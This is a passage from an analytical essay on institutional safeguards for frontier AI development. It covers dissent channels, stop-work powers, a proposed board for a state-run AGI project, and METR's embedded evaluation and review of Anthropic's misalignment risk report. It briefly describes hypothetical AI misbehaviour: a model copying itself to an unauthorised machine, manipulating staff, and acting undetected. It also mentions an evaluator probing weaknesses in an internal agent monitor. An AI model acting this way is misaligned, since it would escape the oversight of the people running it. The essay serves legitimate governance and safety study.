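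Closer state control could also give engineers some rights they now lack. A 2013 law protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. If engineers became federal employees, most would come under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which lets them report a substantial and specific danger without having to show that it threatens 50 people. But that Act doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules and might well run a secret AI project. Even where it did apply, engineers could report more kinds of danger but could lawfully tell fewer people.

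## Institutional designs that keep engineers' oversight under central authority

A law against retaliation may save an engineer's job, but it doesn't require anyone to examine her argument or pause the work during that review. Other dangerous industries have procedures for both. Useful points of comparison are who may start a procedure, who decides and how quickly, what protects the person who spoke up, and how the procedure has worked in practice.

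### Procedures from other industries

| Procedure | Who may start it | Who decides | How fast | What protects the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing Professional Opinions, US nuclear regulator | A member of the regulator's staff | A senior manager, after a panel reports | Months | A ban on retaliation, and a surrogate |
| NASA's technical authority | Engineers and safety staff outside the programme's chain of command | Successively higher officials | In time for a launch decision | A separate chain of command and budget |
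| Confidential aviation reporting | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Nobody rules on the report | No immediate effect | Anonymity and limited relief from penalties |
| Stop-work authority | Any worker | Supervisors, once the work has stopped | Seconds or minutes | A ban on retaliation |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its dissent process Differing Professional Opinions. An employee who disagrees with an official technical position submits a written objection, which a panel of three examines. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the panel's members ideally know the subject and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel advises a senior manager, who makes the decision, and the employee can appeal the decision to a higher official.

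Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand stronger shaking from nearby faults. A manager rejected his case in May 2014, and the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal that September. Peck got a full technical answer, unlike the NASA engineers who asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. But the answer took 14 months, and the regulator did not order the plant to shut down in the meantime.

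Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and that those who did use them have occasionally faced retaliation, even though most agencies forbid it.

NASA's technical authority, which it created after the Columbia accident, deals with disputes before a decision is made, not after. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. Separate engineering, safety and medical authorities are responsible for technical standards, and the programme doesn't control their budgets. If the two sides disagree, they take the dispute up a level together, and it can go as high as NASA's Administrator.

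NASA's technical authority let engineers take their objections to the top of the agency but left the final decision to the Administrator. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and launched anyway, reasoning that the astronauts could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is almost no evidence about whether Griffin judged the risk correctly. He did know who objected and why, whereas the officials who launched Challenger had never heard that the contractor originally advised against it.

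Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a 1974 crash, in which a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach chart. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove names and send out alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

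The system has received around two million reports. A related programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008, when the airline and its pilots' union could not agree on how far a report should protect a pilot from discipline. AI companies could use a similar system, because an engineer at one company may see a near miss that is about to happen at another. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, though, because perhaps six people know how a particular unreleased model behaved on a given day, whereas any of thousands of pilots could have reported an odd landing.

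Stop-work authority is the fastest of these procedures. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord if they suspect a defect or danger. A team leader comes over, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers pull the cord so often that nobody treats it as an accusation. The cord works less well for problems that no single worker can see. In 2009 and 2010, for example, Toyota recalled millions of cars over problems with floor mats and sticking accelerator pedals, which were mostly design faults.

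Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had much the same formal right to stop unsafe work as Toyota's workers. Nobody used it on April 20, 2010, despite abnormal results from a pressure test, and the blowout that evening killed 11 people. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, nearly half thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

American law offers a narrower right. The Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) that an employer may not punish workers for refusing a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this would let a person stop working but not halt a whole project. AI engineers are also seldom the ones in physical danger.

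### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise their controls into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who do the work, who are responsible for its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board. At an AI company, the engineers running an experiment would be in the first line and a central safety office in the second. Most AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 had no internal audit team to serve as the third.

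The model relies on each line continuing to work as the others are added. Sagan doubted that this holds for nuclear guards. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities had blurred and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. This was the commission's judgement, not a measurement, but it comes close to describing crowding out in an industry full of well-paid experts. Individual feedback, which reduced slackening in the experiments on pairs of checkers, might help too.

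### A plan for a state-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a plan to keep a single, government-controlled project to build AGI from becoming more dangerous than the present arrangement, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. The plan draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and nobody has tried it.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the US government uses to send critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials still rehearse using it, aiming to deliver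 a message within ten minutes.

An engineer who objected to a decision could use a dissent process based on the NRC's. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers channels that must resolve a disagreement to channels used only to inform leaders of it. Members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panel. Contractors could also use the process, and a surrogate could argue the case to keep the engineer anonymous.

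The surrogate is a good idea, but it can't always hide who complained. If only six people saw a test result, a resentful manager has at least a one in six chance of guessing the right person, and the details of the argument will usually improve those odds. Legal protection therefore still matters, but the US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether existing whistleblower law covers people who use dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress settle the question, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

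A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would sit above the staff. It would approve or forbid training at each new scale and each important internal use of a model. Before every such step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and the riskiest steps would need a supermajority. The teams would therefore have to show that a step was safe, which is where the Columbia investigators thought the burden of proof belonged. An engineer who dissented could hope to reach people whose only job was to judge safety, whereas most dissent channels end with a manager who has a schedule to keep.

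A risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step. This separation is meant to keep the desire to proceed from influencing the estimate.

### A pause, hour by hour

The plan's boldest feature would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run. The example below uses an invented incident and invented times, but it follows the steps Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

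| Time | What happens | Who can keep the run stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | An engineer sees a model in training try to copy files to a machine it has no reason to use. She calls the duty officer, who must halt the run | The engineer |
| By 3:00 a.m. | She sends her reasons to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams | Senior staff |
| By about 7:00 a.m. | The teams find the threat credible and alert the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch | More senior staff |
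| That day or later | The technical team presents a safety case for restarting, and the board votes | The board |

Senior staff would take turns as duty officer. While on duty, the officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order an immediate halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre would have no connection to the outside world.

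The plan leaves open whether the run restarts if a longer pause needs senior approval and the senior person is asleep at 3:00 a.m. It would be safer to keep the run stopped until somebody with authority decided to restart it. The final vote already works that way, since Hastings-Woodhouse lists resuming training after a pause among the decisions that could require a supermajority. On a five-member board that needed four votes to restart, any two members could keep the run stopped.

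Short false alarms would not cost very much. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an idle hour costs $200,000. Suppose the feared accident would do $1 billion of damage and a pause would prevent it. An hour's pause is then worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 5,000. A week's pause would cost about $34 million and be worth it only if the chance were above about 1 in 30. It therefore makes sense to let a junior engineer stop the run for an hour on a hunch, and to ask for better evidence and more senior approval as the pause goes on. If 500 staff each caused one mistaken hour-long pause a year, the project would lose only about 6% of its time.

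A saboteur could also abuse the power to halt work. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk and limits it by requiring senior approval after the first hour. A spy would gain more from stealing the model than from delaying the project by an hour, and a record of who asked for each halt would soon reveal repeated abuse. The alternative would let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review quickly. That would protect the schedule better, but it would fail if a model could do irreversible damage within minutes, a possibility the plan calls speculative but hard to rule out.

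The more likely failure seems to be that engineers won't use their power to halt a run. An engineer who does can't stay anonymous by going through a surrogate, because the duty officer knows who called and she has to explain herself within the hour. If she is wrong, several hundred colleagues will know that she stopped the most important experiment in the country. The project could counter this reluctance by making stops routine, as Toyota does. It could hold unannounced drills, or plant harmless faults and see whether anyone calls.

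### Evaluators inside the companies

Private companies have begun to try another design, in which outsiders work alongside the engineers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. This access lets evaluators check whether anyone at the company reads its safety alerts, which they cannot see if they only test a finished model from outside.

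The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

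In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators start with less access and need permission to publish.

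Having independent evaluators work inside the company could help engineers, because answering a question from someone at the next desk takes less courage than filing a complaint. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Details of the models' architecture remain off limits to the evaluators because they may also work for competitors. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, one of whom had been METR's main contact, engineers elsewhere will probably also want written guidance on what they may say.

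Evaluators need a way to report serious findings. Charnock and colleagues set out four options: no formal route, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, and the government. They recommend using the last three in order. A named senior employee would have to respond to each finding, and serious or unresolved ones would go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the worst cases would go to a government body if everyone else had failed to act. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted, and the evaluators would report publicly at least quarterly.

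That route would bypass the compliance team that now decides whether OpenAI's board hears an employee's safety concern, but it still includes no power to stop anything. An evaluator who reported at 2:00 a.m. that a model was copying itself would depend on the senior employee answering the phone.

Auditing is a related idea that relies less on being on site. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that outsiders use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois now requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. An audit tests whether a company did what it promised, so it would do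 little for an engineer whose company made weak promises and kept them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot choose or dismiss their supervisors.

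Gyges is right about authority, but the argument about independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR has continued to criticise the company since.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses at length whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its case rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from more occasional misalignment.

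Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

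The review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which let Jurkovic and colleagues judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. They could also compare it with the public version, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it looked. An outside reader could not have discovered this. An engineer who had been saying the same thing inside the company would now have had the reviewers' support.

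METR's reviewers could not establish whether the internal report was accurate or complete, because they had no wider access to Anthropic's systems and data. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

A second team at METR had much better access. It spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data on Anthropic's research and interviewing employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk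 had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted a lot from the November review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He may well be right, but readers now have to trust METR more than they did in October. The October review had no redactions and rested on one document, while the November review rested on far better evidence, much of which outsiders cannot see.

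### Worker representation

Engineers did not choose the evaluators, who answer to their own organisations. Safety committees do give staff their own representatives. In many countries, these committees bring workers and managers together to discuss hazards and accidents, but they usually have no power to order anything. Oregon's experience with compulsory committees suggests they lead to more enforcement where workers also have a union.

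Sweden gives workers' representatives more power. If a task puts employees in immediate and serious danger and the employer won't act, a safety representative can order the work to stop until a government inspector rules. This resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's pause but has two advantages. The representative can take the blame in place of the colleague who noticed the problem, and the person who settles the dispute doesn't work for the employer. However, the Swedish power protects employees, while a dangerous AI model mostly threatens other people. An inspector would also need enough technical knowledge to rule quickly on a training run.

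The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras goes much further in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), proposing that large companies be governed by two chambers, as many countries are. Shareholders would elect one and employees the other, and major decisions would need a majority in both. At an AI company, the employees' chamber could refuse to appoint a chief executive who ignored safety, or reject a plan to release models faster.

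A chamber of employees would be poorly suited to stopping a test at 2:00 a.m., and its members might not vote for caution. OpenAI's staff used something like this power in November 2023 to bring Altman back. Employees who own valuable shares may vote much as shareholders do. The chamber would also represent the sales and legal departments, so its majority might know no more about a model's dangers than the board does. Its best use for safety might be a modest one, such as choosing the members of a dissent panel.

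### Which designs need the state, and which need distance from it

| Design | What it needs from the state | Whom it must be independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent panel | Little, though a law can require one | The manager whose decision is in dispute |
| Confidential reporting | A promise not to punish people for what they report | Whoever can punish them |
| Stop-work power for safety representatives | An inspector who can rule quickly | The employer |
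| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | An act of Congress | The project's leaders and the President |
| Embedded evaluators | A right of access that the company can't withdraw | The company, or the government if it runs the project |
| Employees' chamber | A change in company law | Executives and shareholders |

An oversight body can be independent and still be part of the government. Pilots trusted NASA with reports of their mistakes, even though it is a federal agency like the FAA, because it could not take away their licences. A state-run AI project could copy this by sending engineers' reports to an agency with no stake in the project's success and no power over anyone's career.

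The harder problem is that the President has authority over all the agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board appointed much as the NRC's five commissioners are, by the President with the Senate's consent. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without alleging misconduct. If a President could do the same to the board of an AGI project, two members who refused to restart a training run might soon be dismissed, and the supermajority rule would then keep the run paused only until their replacements arrived.

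The weakness of private companies is that evaluators depend on the company instead of on politicians. Anthropic's evaluators, for example, work there because Anthropic agreed to it. Congress could make their access a legal right, which would make them less dependent on the company but more dependent on the state. If the state then took over the company, the evaluators would need security clearances, and the government they were evaluating would decide who got one.
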